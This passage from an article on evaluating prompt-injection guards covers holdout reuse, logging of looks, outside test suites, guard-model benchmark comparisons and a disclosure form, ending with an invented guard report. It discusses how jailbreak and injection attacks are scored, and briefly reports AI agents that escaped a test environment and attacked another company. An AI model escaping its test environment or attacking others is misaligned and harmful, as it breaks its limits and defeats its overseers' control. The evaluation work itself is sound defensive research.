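When the tuning score is close to the holdout score, Thresholdout returns the tuning score, so the analyst learns only that the two are close. The noise provides differential privacy, which means that changing any one holdout case barely changes the probability of any answer. Dwork and colleagues proved that conclusions drawn from such answers also hold, with high probability, for new data from the same source. The budget falls only when the analyst has overfitted the tuning data, so the number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout. In their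 simulation, with *T* set to 0.04, Thresholdout stopped the analyst from overfitting the holdout, though its answers could be off by up to about 0.04.

It wouldn't help the invented team, because their holdout is far too small. For 20 questions, a tolerance of 5 points and 95% confidence, the theorem sets *σ* at about 0.007 points. One attack in 100 moves the guard's recall by one point, about 140 times as much, so the noise would be too small to hide the change. Even for a budget of one, the theorem requires about 2,400 cases multiplied by an unspecified constant.

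The budget is also a problem for people who write rules by hand. Their guard will probably block nearly every attack in the tuning split, so its block rate there will be far from its holdout rate each time, and each question will use up part of the budget. The proof also assumes that the holdout is an independent sample of the cases that matter, which a self-written suite isn't. Roth describes the rule that a program may assess a holdout only once as the limiting case of this approach. With 100 attacks, one assessment is about all the holdout can support.

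### Systems with a short description

People have reused some machine-learning benchmarks for years, and the scores have held up better than the worst case suggests. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, offer an explanation. (This is Aaron Roth, who also worked on Thresholdout. The author of the workflow grammar and the leakage study is Simon Roth.)

Their argument starts from the same point, that the margin has to cover every system the looks could have led to. Suppose a capable stranger could rebuild the final system from a short description, the training data and general knowledge of the field. Then there can be no more such systems than there are descriptions of that length, however many looks went into the search. The number of descriptions therefore replaces *k* in the Hoeffding margin. A search with 300 looks might end in "a 12-layer model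 with this optimiser and a large batch size", which contains very little information about the particular cases in the benchmark.

They tested this with AI agents, which, unlike human researchers, can start again with no memory. An agent called the explorer improved a model for up to several hundred rounds, seeing its score on a validation set each time. Another agent summarised the winning strategy in at most 32 or 64 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). A fresh agent, the reproducer, received only that summary, the training data and some starter code. They ran this on eight datasets, including census records, images and text.

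With a 32-token summary, the reproducer matched the explorer to within 5% at 38 of the 41 points where the explorer had improved on its best score. With an empty summary, it got no further than the explorer's first attempt, so the summaries did carry information. For one language model, 16 tokens were enough but 8 were not.

According to the argument, gains from memorising the validation set will be lost in the summary. To test this, Bertran and colleagues gave explorers the validation examples themselves and told them to maximise validation accuracy "at all costs". At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation score was more than 10% better than the score on separate data. At each of those 38, the reproducers, now with 128 tokens, failed to match the explorer. They also failed at 6 of the other 64, so a failure to reproduce is strong evidence of overfitting but not proof.

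The guarantee is much weaker than the experimental evidence. It covers the reproducer's model and guarantees nothing about the explorer's. It is also loose, with a margin of about 20 points for a 32-token description, a 100,000-token vocabulary and 5,000 validation cases. Bertran and colleagues acknowledge this, and say their summaries use far fewer phrases than the formula allows for. They also can't rule out that the agents' underlying model was trained on some of the validation data, which would bypass the summary altogether.

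They get tighter margins by limiting what the explorer sees. In this version, called a ladder, each look shows only whether the new model beat the best so far, and the run ends after a set number of improvements, which reduces the number of possible histories. With 50 looks, at most 7 improvements and 5,000 cases, the margin runs from 2.4 points at the first improvement to 4.7 at the seventh. On all eight datasets, the explorers did as well with yes-or-no answers as with full scores, so the extra detail seems to have been of little use to them. With 20 looks, at most 4 improvements and 100 attacks, the same formula gives the invented guard a margin of 24.4 points, compared with 29.6 without the limit.

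A guard made of hand-written rules may be hard to describe briefly. It could be a list of 300 phrases, some of them from the holdout, instead of one rule such as "Flag instructions addressed to the agent inside tool output." The invented team could check by giving a fresh coding agent the tuning split and a two-sentence description of the guard, then scoring the guard it builds. If that guard does much worse than the original on the holdout, the original may be fitted to what the team learned from the looks, or the description may have left out generally useful rules. Reading the rules that catch the extra attacks would help to tell which. Like the ladder, this check addresses only information from the looks, not what the authors remember.

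### How much harm repeated looks do

Measurements of the actual harm disagree, at least on the surface. The oldest and most reassuring result comes from *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), which covers more than a hundred competitions on Kaggle, a site where people compete to build the best predictive model. Competitors could check their progress repeatedly against a holdout that determined a public ranking, and a separate test set, used once, determined the final one. Comparing the two rankings gave "little evidence of substantial overfitting". Coding agents can now try hundreds of versions overnight, but when Bertran and colleagues' explorers did roughly that with ordinary score feedback, their validation scores stayed close to their scores on separate data.

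In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Fregonara (2026) deliberately broke the textbook rule against tuning a model's settings on the test set, using two image-style benchmarks, MNIST-1D and CIFAR-10. Doing so raised scores by a real amount, but often a small one compared with other sources of noise. In many cases it picked the same model as tuning on validation data would have, and the ranking of models didn't change. The public abstract doesn't give the size of the effect, and the full text is under embargo until June 2027.

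On 2,047 tabular datasets, Roth compared picking the model configuration with the best test score to picking one at random. Picking by test score raised AUC by an average of 0.022 with five configurations to choose from, 0.040 with ten, and 0.044 with all nineteen. With ten, 92% of datasets showed a gain.

Part of that gain is real, because the best of ten configurations is often better than a random one. Roth estimated the part due to luck by measuring the gain from picking the best of ten random seeds, assuming that seeds differ only by luck. By this estimate, luck accounts for about 90% of the gain on datasets of the median size, about 1,900 rows, but only 10% at 10,000 rows. The remaining gain of about 0.035 persists at 100,000 rows, and Roth doesn't count it as leakage.

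The split is less certain than those percentages make it look. Two of Roth's experiments give different gains for the best of ten seeds, 0.045 in one and 0.016 in the other (for random forests). The gain from luck should shrink with the square root of the sample size, from 0.059 at 2,000 rows to about 0.037 at 5,000. Roth measured 0.007 at 5,000, but on a different group of datasets, which probably explains some of the fall. With one configuration on each side, the difference should be zero, but the "leaky" score was 0.021 lower on average and higher in only 20% of datasets. Roth attributes this to noise, but over 2,047 datasets it looks more like a systematic difference between the two procedures, which could affect the other figures too.

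Even so, sample size and the number of choices explain much of the disagreement. CIFAR-10's test set has 10,000 images, which gives a Hoeffding margin of only 2.3 points even for 1,000 models fixed in advance. Bertran and colleagues used validation sets of at least 5,000 cases for the tasks they scored by accuracy. When Roth cut datasets down to 200 rows, about the size of the invented holdout, the average gain from peeking rose to 0.068, and at 50 rows it rose to 0.115. Beyond ten or so choices, adding more matters less than one might expect, partly because the candidates resemble one another. Roth found the same gain of 0.013 from choosing among 1, 5 or 11 algorithms, and thinks their errors were too similar for extra candidates to make a lucky score much more likely.

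The studies also measured different things. The Kaggle study compared rankings, which can stay correct even when every score is too high by the same amount. Fregonara's finding about preserved rankings has the same limit. It helps someone choosing between models but does little to support the guard team's claim, which is an absolute figure of 94%.

Researchers disagree even about the best-known case. Recht and colleagues built a new test set for ImageNet, a widely used image benchmark, and found accuracy 11 to 14 points lower than on the original. Roth reads this as evidence that years of reusing the original test set had inflated the scores. Bertran and colleagues point out that improvements on the old test set mostly carried over to the new one, which suggests that reuse wasn't the main cause.

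Roth's smallest datasets and the best-of-20 calculation both suggest that the score on a holdout of 100 attacks would be several points too high. They are closer precedents than Kaggle and CIFAR-10, which are not good ones for a holdout of that size.

### Keeping a log of looks

The team can estimate the inflation only if it knows how many looks there were. The scoring program should write the log itself, before it displays a result, so that nobody can leave out a run because they disliked the result. The team should be able to add entries to the log but not delete them. Each entry should record the date, the hashes of the guard and the holdout, who or what received the result, the form of the result, and, added later, what changed because of it.

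An invented log for the guard might look like this:

| Who received the result | What it revealed | What changed afterwards | Looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| An engineer | 88 of 100 attacks blocked | Two new rules | 1 |
| A coding agent, running eight versions overnight | Whether each beat the best so far | The agent kept the fifth version | 8 |
| A product manager, from a slide | 91 of 100 | The team lowered the threshold | 1 |
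| An engineer, rerunning the same guard after a crash | 91 of 100 again | Nothing | 0 |
| A client, after the team froze the guard | 94 of 100 | Nothing yet | 0 |

The product manager can't edit the guard but can ask for changes, so that counts as a look. The rerun revealed nothing new. The client's result doesn't affect the frozen version, but if the team hears about it and starts on version 2, the result counts as a look for version 2.

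Programs can also check the holdout score without anyone noticing. Some training programs check the score after every round and stop when it no longer improves. Roth found that using the test set for this raised AUC by 0.008 on average, with a gain in 76% of datasets. A log of training launches would count all these checks as one look, so the scorer has to log each call.

When the team isn't sure whether something was a look, it should count it as one. It can then report the total beside the score, as in "94 of 100 attacks, after 10 earlier looks at the same cases". Readers can't calculate an exact correction from the total, because the correction also depends on how similar the tested versions were, but they can tell that the score didn't come from a first look.

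### Replacing a spent holdout

The team should decide when to retire the holdout before using it, because a good score makes people reluctant to give it up. The counting argument gives a budget. If every answer is a single yes or no, the team can take *k* looks as long as

2^*k* − 1 ≤ (*d*/2) · e^(2*nt*²)

where *t* is the margin it is willing to accept. For a 5-point margin at 95% confidence, 5,000 independent attacks allow 30 looks and 1,000 allow 2. A hundred don't allow even one, though with 1,000 attacks and a 10-point margin the team could take 23. The bound is cautious, so a team might reasonably allow itself a few more looks, but it should fix the number first.

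A workable rule would be to retire the holdout when the number of looks reaches the budget, or as soon as anyone who can change the guard sees a held-out case or learns which cases the guard missed. The retired cases go into the tuning split, where the team can read them and fix the failures they reveal. The next score comes from a reserve of cases that the team set aside at the start and has never scored. The team should open the whole reserve at once, since adding fresh cases to the old holdout would mix a clean score with an inflated one.

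Akarajaradwong and colleagues divided NitiBench+ into a secret test split of 500 items, a public validation split of 498, and a reserve of 672 that will replace the test split if it leaks. For 13 models, scores on the public and secret splits differed by an average of 0.05 on a 10-point scale and never by more than 0.16. The researchers treat a much higher public score as a sign that a model has trained on the public split. This check wouldn't detect overuse of the secret split, which would raise the secret score and could hide the effect of training on the public split.

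Their reserve is larger than the test split, but it can't supply a replacement with the same number of items from each area of law. The test split contains 29 or 30 items from each of 17 areas, and the reserve is whatever was left over. Securities and finance has only 56 items in total, so at most 27 remained after the test split, and the public split took most of those. It is better to draw the reserve first, in the same way as the holdout.

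When the team opens its reserve, it should score the existing guard on it before changing anything. The difference between that score and the guard's last score on the old holdout estimates how much the looks inflated the earlier score. With 100 attacks in each set and a true recall of 90%, chance can produce a difference of about 8 points, so only a larger drop would be good evidence of inflation.

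The invented team has little to hold in reserve, since any new variants would come from the same 20 templates. It would do better to score its system on the holdout only once and have new templates written, preferably by someone else, before it needs another score.

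## Testing with outside cases and reporting the result

If the guard's authors write the new templates themselves, they will rely on the same understanding of the threat that they used to build the guard. To find what they overlooked, they need outside cases. They could use a suite published by other people, hire writers who haven't seen the guard, collect incidents that happen after the freeze, or ask an outside body to run a test. Each option has drawbacks and can become contaminated in its own way.

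### Where outside cases come from

A public suite is the easiest option and often takes only a few hours to run. It includes attacks and labels from people with different assumptions, and readers can compare the guard with other systems scored on the same cases. But the vendor of the guard's language model may have trained on the suite, and the guard's authors may have borrowed from it. A team could also try five suites and publish only the best score, so it should name its suites before scoring and report the results on all of them.

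A low score on an outside suite can partly reflect a poor fit between the detector's threshold and the suite. In *PIDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for prompt-injection detectors, researchers scored two ready-made detectors at the usual threshold of 0.5, then searched a separate part of the suite for better thresholds. The search gave 0.002 for one detector and 0.986 for the other, and the researchers took such extreme values as a sign of mismatch. Changing the threshold fixed neither detector. One gained F1 but raised more false alarms, and the other still flagged every benign input in the part of the suite that tests unfamiliar structure. A team should report the score at the threshold it ships, along with the AUC, which doesn't depend on a threshold.

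Talwar (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Evaluability*, works out when a score stays accurate even though the developer may have trained on the test cases. If the evaluator sees only the system's answers to those cases, the score stays accurate only when a small number of inputs accounts for nearly all use. Talwar's example is a transit agency's chatbot. Riders constantly ask what a monthly pass costs, so a right answer matters even if the question is all over the internet. Similarly, suppose 1,000 known texts made up 95% of the attacks on a guard. If the team tested all 1,000 and weighted each by how often attackers use it, the score could be off by at most 5 points, even if the team had written the guard from that list. Attackers reword things, so few guards will meet this condition, and the rest need fresh cases.

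Commissioned writers can supply outside cases. The team gives them a plain description of the agent and of what an attacker might want, but not the guard, its phrase list or any example from the suite. Their attacks also let the team estimate *k*, the share of attacks that its own templates cover. Commissioning them takes days of skilled work, and somebody has to check the labels. The writers lose their independence if the team sends back a first batch as "unrealistic", and they lose some of it if they ask the same language model as the team for ideas. If the team pays them for each attack that gets through, they will write harder attacks than ordinary attackers would, and the guard's score will be lower than its recall in use.

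Incidents that happen after the freeze show what attackers actually do, and the authors can't have read them while writing the rules. But they arrive slowly, often contain private data, and the team sees a biased sample of them. Suppose attackers try the invented guard 100 times after the freeze and it blocks 40. The team finds those 40 in the guard's logs, and users report 30 of the 60 that got through. The team would count 40 blocked out of 70 known attacks, or 57%, although the guard blocked 40%. If the team counted only user reports, the guard would seem to have caught nothing. An incident also stops being outside evidence once the team adds a rule in response to it.

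An outside body can choose the cases, run the guard and publish the score whether or not the team likes it. This is the most expensive option. Angulo and colleagues describe the terms of a recent investigation into OpenAI agents that escaped a test environment in July 2026 and attacked another company. The three investigators, two from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one working for Redwood Research, spent six days on site. They took no payment but accepted about $400,000 in credits for using OpenAI's models. They relied on OpenAI for technical details of the attack, and OpenAI redacted parts of the report. These terms don't discredit the investigation, but readers need the same information about a guard's outside tester, including whether the tester could see the guard's responses and try again. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against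 Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) cites research in which testers who were free to adapt defeated defences with strong published scores.

### One defence, two suites

In *GuardNet*, Neves, da Cruz Filho and colleagues (2026) scored their detector of prompt injections and jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules) on their own suite and an outside one. They had a language model write the 50 cases in their own suite, partly because detectors may have trained on the public suites. The outside suite was JBB-Behaviors, a public set of 200 harmful and harmless requests.

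| Measure | Own suite | Outside suite |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.947 | 0.747 |
| Best F1 | 0.92 | 0.714 |
| Benign inputs wrongly flagged | 10% | 53% |

Neves and colleagues acknowledge that the F1 of 0.92 involved some leakage. They searched for the best threshold on the same 50 cases, and at the default threshold the F1 was 0.77. They had also scored at least eight versions of the system on those cases.

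The GuardNet paper calls the outside test blind, but the F1 it reports is again the best from a search over thresholds, this time on the outside cases. Half of those cases are harmful, so a filter that flagged everything would have an F1 of 0.667, not far below GuardNet's 0.714. AUROC is the fairest comparison because it doesn't depend on the threshold or the mix of cases. It fell from close to perfect on the in-house test to about halfway between perfect and chance on the outside one.

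They also report that ProtectAI v2 scored a perfect F1 of 1.000 on their own suite and 0.000 on the outside one, and treat this as evidence that it had memorised public attacks. This evidence is weaker than it looks. The 0.000 is supposed to be the best F1 from a search over thresholds, but a low enough threshold would flag everything and score 0.667, so the search can't have gone low enough. In *PIDS-Bench*, the best threshold for ProtectAI's detector was 0.002. ProtectAI v2 is also built to find prompt injections, whereas JBB-Behaviors consists of plain requests, some harmful, with no planted instructions. Its AUROC of 0.600 shows that it does badly on this suite, but that could be because it wasn't built for the task, not because it memorised attacks.

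Young ran a similar outside comparison, testing ten guard models from several companies on about 1,300 prompts, mostly from published datasets, and 145 newly written ones. The best model on the public prompts, Qwen3Guard-8B, got 91.0% of them right but only 33.8% of the new ones. Young warns that the margin of error on the new prompts is about 8 points either way.

The two sets also differ in their mix of attacks and benign prompts. By Young's totals, about 500 of the public prompts are benign, compared with 10 of the new ones. A model that lets nearly everything through will therefore score much higher on the public set, even if it catches the same share of attacks in both. The last two columns below, calculated from Young's totals, remove this effect. The ranges allow for the model getting anywhere from none to all of the 10 new benign prompts right.

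| Guard model | Right, public prompts | Right, new prompts | Public attacks caught | New attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84–85% | 37–45% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

The drop is real and large for the two strongest models. LlamaGuard-3-8B's 26-point fall in accuracy comes almost entirely from the different mix of attacks and benign prompts, since it caught about a fifth of the attacks in both sets. Young suggests that Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B may be a better choice against new attacks because its accuracy fell least, but it got about a third of the benign prompts wrong.

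Young can't show why the strong models did worse on the new prompts. Their training data may have included the public prompts, or the new prompts may be of a different kind. Young also wrote the new prompts and acknowledges possibly favouring attack styles that seemed likely to succeed. A test suite written by an outsider is independent of the people who built the guard but still reflects the outsider's own assumptions.

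The bias can be stronger when the outsider has a competing system. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) compares LLM Guard, a ready-made detector, with models the researchers trained themselves. LLM Guard did substantially worse on three of their test sets, including one drawn from the same kind of data as their models' training set. The researchers put more weight on how much LLM Guard's results varied across test sets than on the ranking, which seems right.

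A team that can't find a neutral tester can pool datasets from many sources and hold out one whole dataset at a time. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) used this method on 18 datasets containing 105,000 prompts, after merging two that used identical system prompts. Eleven of the resulting 17 contained only malicious or only benign prompts, so on an ordinary split a classifier could score well by recognising which dataset a prompt came from. Neves and colleagues cite the study's finding that ordinary splits raised AUC by up to 8.4 points.

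Readers can seldom compare scores from two sources. *Evaluation Cards* (Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) collected about 100,000 published results for 5,816 AI models and found that 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party. When several organisations had reported the same measure, their figures differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. Some of these differences must come from different test settings, which reports rarely give. For results that both a developer and an outsider had published, developers filled in none of the basic fields needed to repeat the test, and outsiders filled in 16.6%.

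### Secret cases and outside checking

Publishing a test suite lets outsiders find wrong labels and unfair cases, but it also lets vendors train on the cases and attackers study them. Yang released all of AgentTrust's scenarios, labels and scripts and invited others to dispute the labels or write their own scenarios. Young published the scores but withheld the detailed prompt templates to prevent misuse.

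Zexun Wang (2026), who had no part in *Malicious SkillBench*, withholds more in *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions*. Wang's system decides whether an AI agent's proposed action should go ahead, run as a simulation first, wait for a person's approval or be blocked. It made the right decision on all 96 test cases, while a set of fixed rules got 58.3% right. Wang publishes the totals but not the cases, the exact thresholds or some of the routing rules, so that the benchmark doesn't become "an implementation playbook". Wang accepts that this limits what the paper can claim and says a perfect score on a protected benchmark doesn't mean the problem is solved.

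Totals alone can suggest that test cases aren't independent. Wang made the 96 cases by replaying 24 scenarios in four kinds of software environment. The system got all 96 right, the fixed rules 56 and a simpler scoring method 36. Two versions of the system with a component removed got 84 and 88. All five numbers are multiples of four, as they would be if the four replays of a scenario always succeeded or failed together. In that case, the perfect score rests on 24 independent observations instead of 96, and the upper bound on the error rate is 11.7% instead of 3.1%. Outsiders still can't check how the cases relate to the rules, which matters more.

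Encrypted evaluation could keep the cases hidden while someone else does the scoring. Talwar cites a method by Chandran and colleagues that uses homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. For the guard, it could work like this:

1. An outside evaluator writes the cases, encrypts them and sends them to the team.
2. The team runs the guard on the encrypted cases, which produces encrypted verdicts.
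3. The evaluator decrypts the verdicts and publishes the score.

The team never sees the cases, and the evaluator never receives the guard. But the calculations are far slower than ordinary ones, and the team would have to turn its phrase-matching rules into arithmetic. A guard that calls a commercial language model couldn't use the method unless the vendor supported it. Encryption alone doesn't prove that the team ran the guard it sells, or that the evaluator labelled the cases correctly. Talwar warns that a hidden test set can leak through repeated measurement, so the evaluator would still have to limit how many scores it releases.

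For a small team, it would be simpler to send the guard to an evaluator who runs it on a private machine and publishes the cases after retiring them, when the score no longer depends on their secrecy.

### A disclosure form and its audit

Angulo and colleagues propose publishing a four-field form with each score. The form covers AI models' abilities in general, but it works for a guard with small changes.

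*Strata* are results for separate groups of cases, such as attacks hidden in emails and attacks hidden in web pages. The entry gives each group's size and score, and whether the team chose the groups before or after scoring. Results by group reveal more about a private holdout than a total does, so they should be released only after the team has finished with those cases.

*Elicitation budget* covers how hard the tester tried to get the system's best performance. A complete entry names the harness and its version, the budget, the number of attempts and how the tester combined them. In a test of ability, too little effort makes a system look worse than it is. In a test of a guard, the attacker's effort matters most, and too little of it makes the guard look better than it is.

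In the *contamination controls* field, the team marks each of the five types of contamination as controlled, not controlled, unknown or not applicable. An "unknown" should come with its reason, so that readers can tell whether nobody could check, the team could have checked but didn't, or someone knows but won't say. The fourth field, *regeneration*, records whether outsiders can make new cases by the same procedure. If they can't, Angulo and colleagues suggest naming a date after which people shouldn't compare scores on the suite.

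An audit of 41 documents measured how much of this information developers and researchers already publish. The documents were 12 system cards (developers' reports on their own models), 20 benchmark papers and 9 third-party reports. Two people who hadn't helped to design the form coded the first evaluation in each document. Of the 38 documents that counted, 13% fully reported an elicitation budget and 39% reported strata. None addressed all five types of contamination, and no system card fully reported any field.

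The two coders' median agreement across the form's eight items was 0.21, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The figure is low partly because some types of contamination were rarely discussed. The coders gave the same code to 79% of documents for derivative and distributional contamination, but the chance-corrected figure was 0.00 because almost no documents addressed those types. The audit therefore doesn't show whether people would agree about documents that did. For strata and acquired contamination, the low agreement reflected real disagreement, as the coders gave the same code to only 45% and 55% of documents. After both coders received the same clarification, 18 disputes about acquired contamination remained, ten of them about whether it could apply to the evaluation at all.

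A buyer shouldn't rank two guards by how many entries say "controlled", because another reader might mark the same evidence differently. The facts written beside each entry, such as "network off, transcripts reviewed", are more useful. A team filling in its own form has an easier job than the coders, because it knows its harness and budget, but it still has to decide which types apply. Angulo and colleagues have since written explicit rules for that decision but haven't tested them. They point out that the rules change an entry in their own printed example from "controlled" to "unknown".

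The disagreement also makes the audit's percentages less certain. The coders differed over whether 11 documents identified the harness well enough, and one of the paper's authors classified all 11 as partial disclosures, which kept them out of the 13%. The figure for strata could have been from 14% to 51%, depending on whose codes one used. The form makes missing answers easy to notice, but it can't prevent false ones, and nobody outside a team can verify what the team writes on it.

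### A complete report for the invented guard

The report below is invented, like the guard. The report combines the form's four fields with the other facts a reader needs. This version of the guard uses hand-written rules and a commercial language model.

| Item | What the team reports |
|---|---|
| Claim | The guard blocks new wordings of 20 known attack templates. |
| Who wrote what | The same three engineers wrote the guard, the 400 cases and the labels. Nobody else checked the labels. |
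| Choice of cases | We drafted 25 templates and dropped 5 that an early guard missed. We haven't scored the finished guard on those 5. |
| Split unit | The single case. We assigned half of the attacks and half of the benign inputs to the holdout at random. |
| Overlap found | No identical cases. All 100 held-out attacks share a template with the tuning split. |
| Freeze evidence | We hashed the cases and scoring rule in our own repository on 2 March. Nobody outside the team can confirm the date. An early guard already existed. |
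| Looks | 10 before the reported score. We lowered the threshold after one of them. |
| Own-suite result | 94 of 100 attacks blocked, 3 of 100 benign inputs wrongly blocked. |
| Strata, chosen after scoring | Attacks blocked in emails: 34 of 34. In web pages: 38 of 40. In calendar invitations: 22 of 26. |
| Testing effort | One run per case at the shipped settings. Nobody adapted an attack after the guard blocked it. |
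| Newly written cases | Two people who hadn't seen the guard or its tests wrote 40 attacks, each from a different template, and collected 100 tool outputs. The guard blocked 22 attacks (95% interval 38% to 71%) and wrongly blocked 18 tool outputs (11% to 27%). |
| Public suite, named beforehand | 118 of 200 attacks blocked in one run at the same settings. |
| Incidents since the freeze | Users reported 4 attacks, all of which the guard had missed. We give no rate, because we hear only about misses. |
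| Test by an outside body | None. |
| Direct contamination | Unknown. The vendor doesn't disclose its model's training data, which may include the public suite. |
| Derivative contamination | Not controlled. We took some templates from public write-ups. |
| Temporal contamination | Unknown. Some cases name web domains that the model may know to be fraudulent. We could have checked this but didn't. |
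| Distributional contamination | Not controlled, because of the shared templates. |
| Acquired contamination | Unknown. We blocked the guard's access to the case files and to everything online except the vendor's model, but nobody monitored whether the block held. |
| Authors' memory | Not controlled. We wrote the held-out attacks and remember many of them. |
| Regeneration | We publish the templates and the script that makes variants. Please don't compare scores on this suite after December 2026. |

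The form has no field for what the authors remember, so the team added one. The team reports 95% intervals only for the newly written cases, because an interval around 94 of 100 would be valid only if the cases were independent and no one had looked at them before.

The 94% on the holdout and the 55% (22 of 40) on the new attacks can both be right. Suppose the team compares the 40 new attacks with its own templates and finds that 16 fit one of them, and that the guard blocked 15 of those 16 (94%) but only 7 of the other 24 (29%). The holdout then gave a fair estimate for known templates, but judging by the new cases, such templates probably make up only about 40% of what an outsider would write. With 40 cases, that share could be from about 25% to 57%.

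If the team has room for only one sentence, it should put the outside result first: "The guard blocked 22 of 40 attacks by people who hadn't seen it, and 94 of 100 variants of our own attacks after 10 earlier looks." Marketing will probably prefer the 94%, so the team should agree on the wording before anyone knows the numbers.

### Judging someone else's report

A reader with limited time should begin with the questions most likely to show how much a score means. Questions about hashes and dates come late in this order, because a test can be perfectly documented and still be circular.

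1. What does the report claim? "Blocks prompt injections" and "blocks new wordings of 20 known attacks" need different evidence.
2. Who wrote the cases and labels, and had they seen the system or its design? If the system's own authors wrote them, the score mostly concerns attacks they had already thought of.
3. Is there an outside result for the same version at the same threshold? If so, start from that number, and check who ran the test and whether they had a competing product.
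4. How many independent units are there? Count templates, sources or scenarios instead of cases, and work out the error bound from that count.
5. What do the tuning split and holdout share, and in which unit did the team check?
6. What did the team choose after seeing results? Look for thresholds, exclusions, repaired cases and a count of looks.
7. Who controlled the evidence for the freeze? Ask for an outside timestamp if the claim depends on the order of events.
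8. Which answers are "unknown", and could the team have found them out?

A report may fail question 2 or 3 and still be useful, as with Wang's perfect score. The benchmark is maintained together with the system, no outsider has scored the system on other cases, and the 96 cases come from 24 scenarios. Readers can't answer questions 5 and 6 because Wang withholds the cases and thresholds. The score is still evidence that the system follows the decision categories its benchmark was designed to exercise, which is close to how Wang describes the result. A buyer who wanted to know how the system handles unfamiliar actions would have to supply their own test cases.
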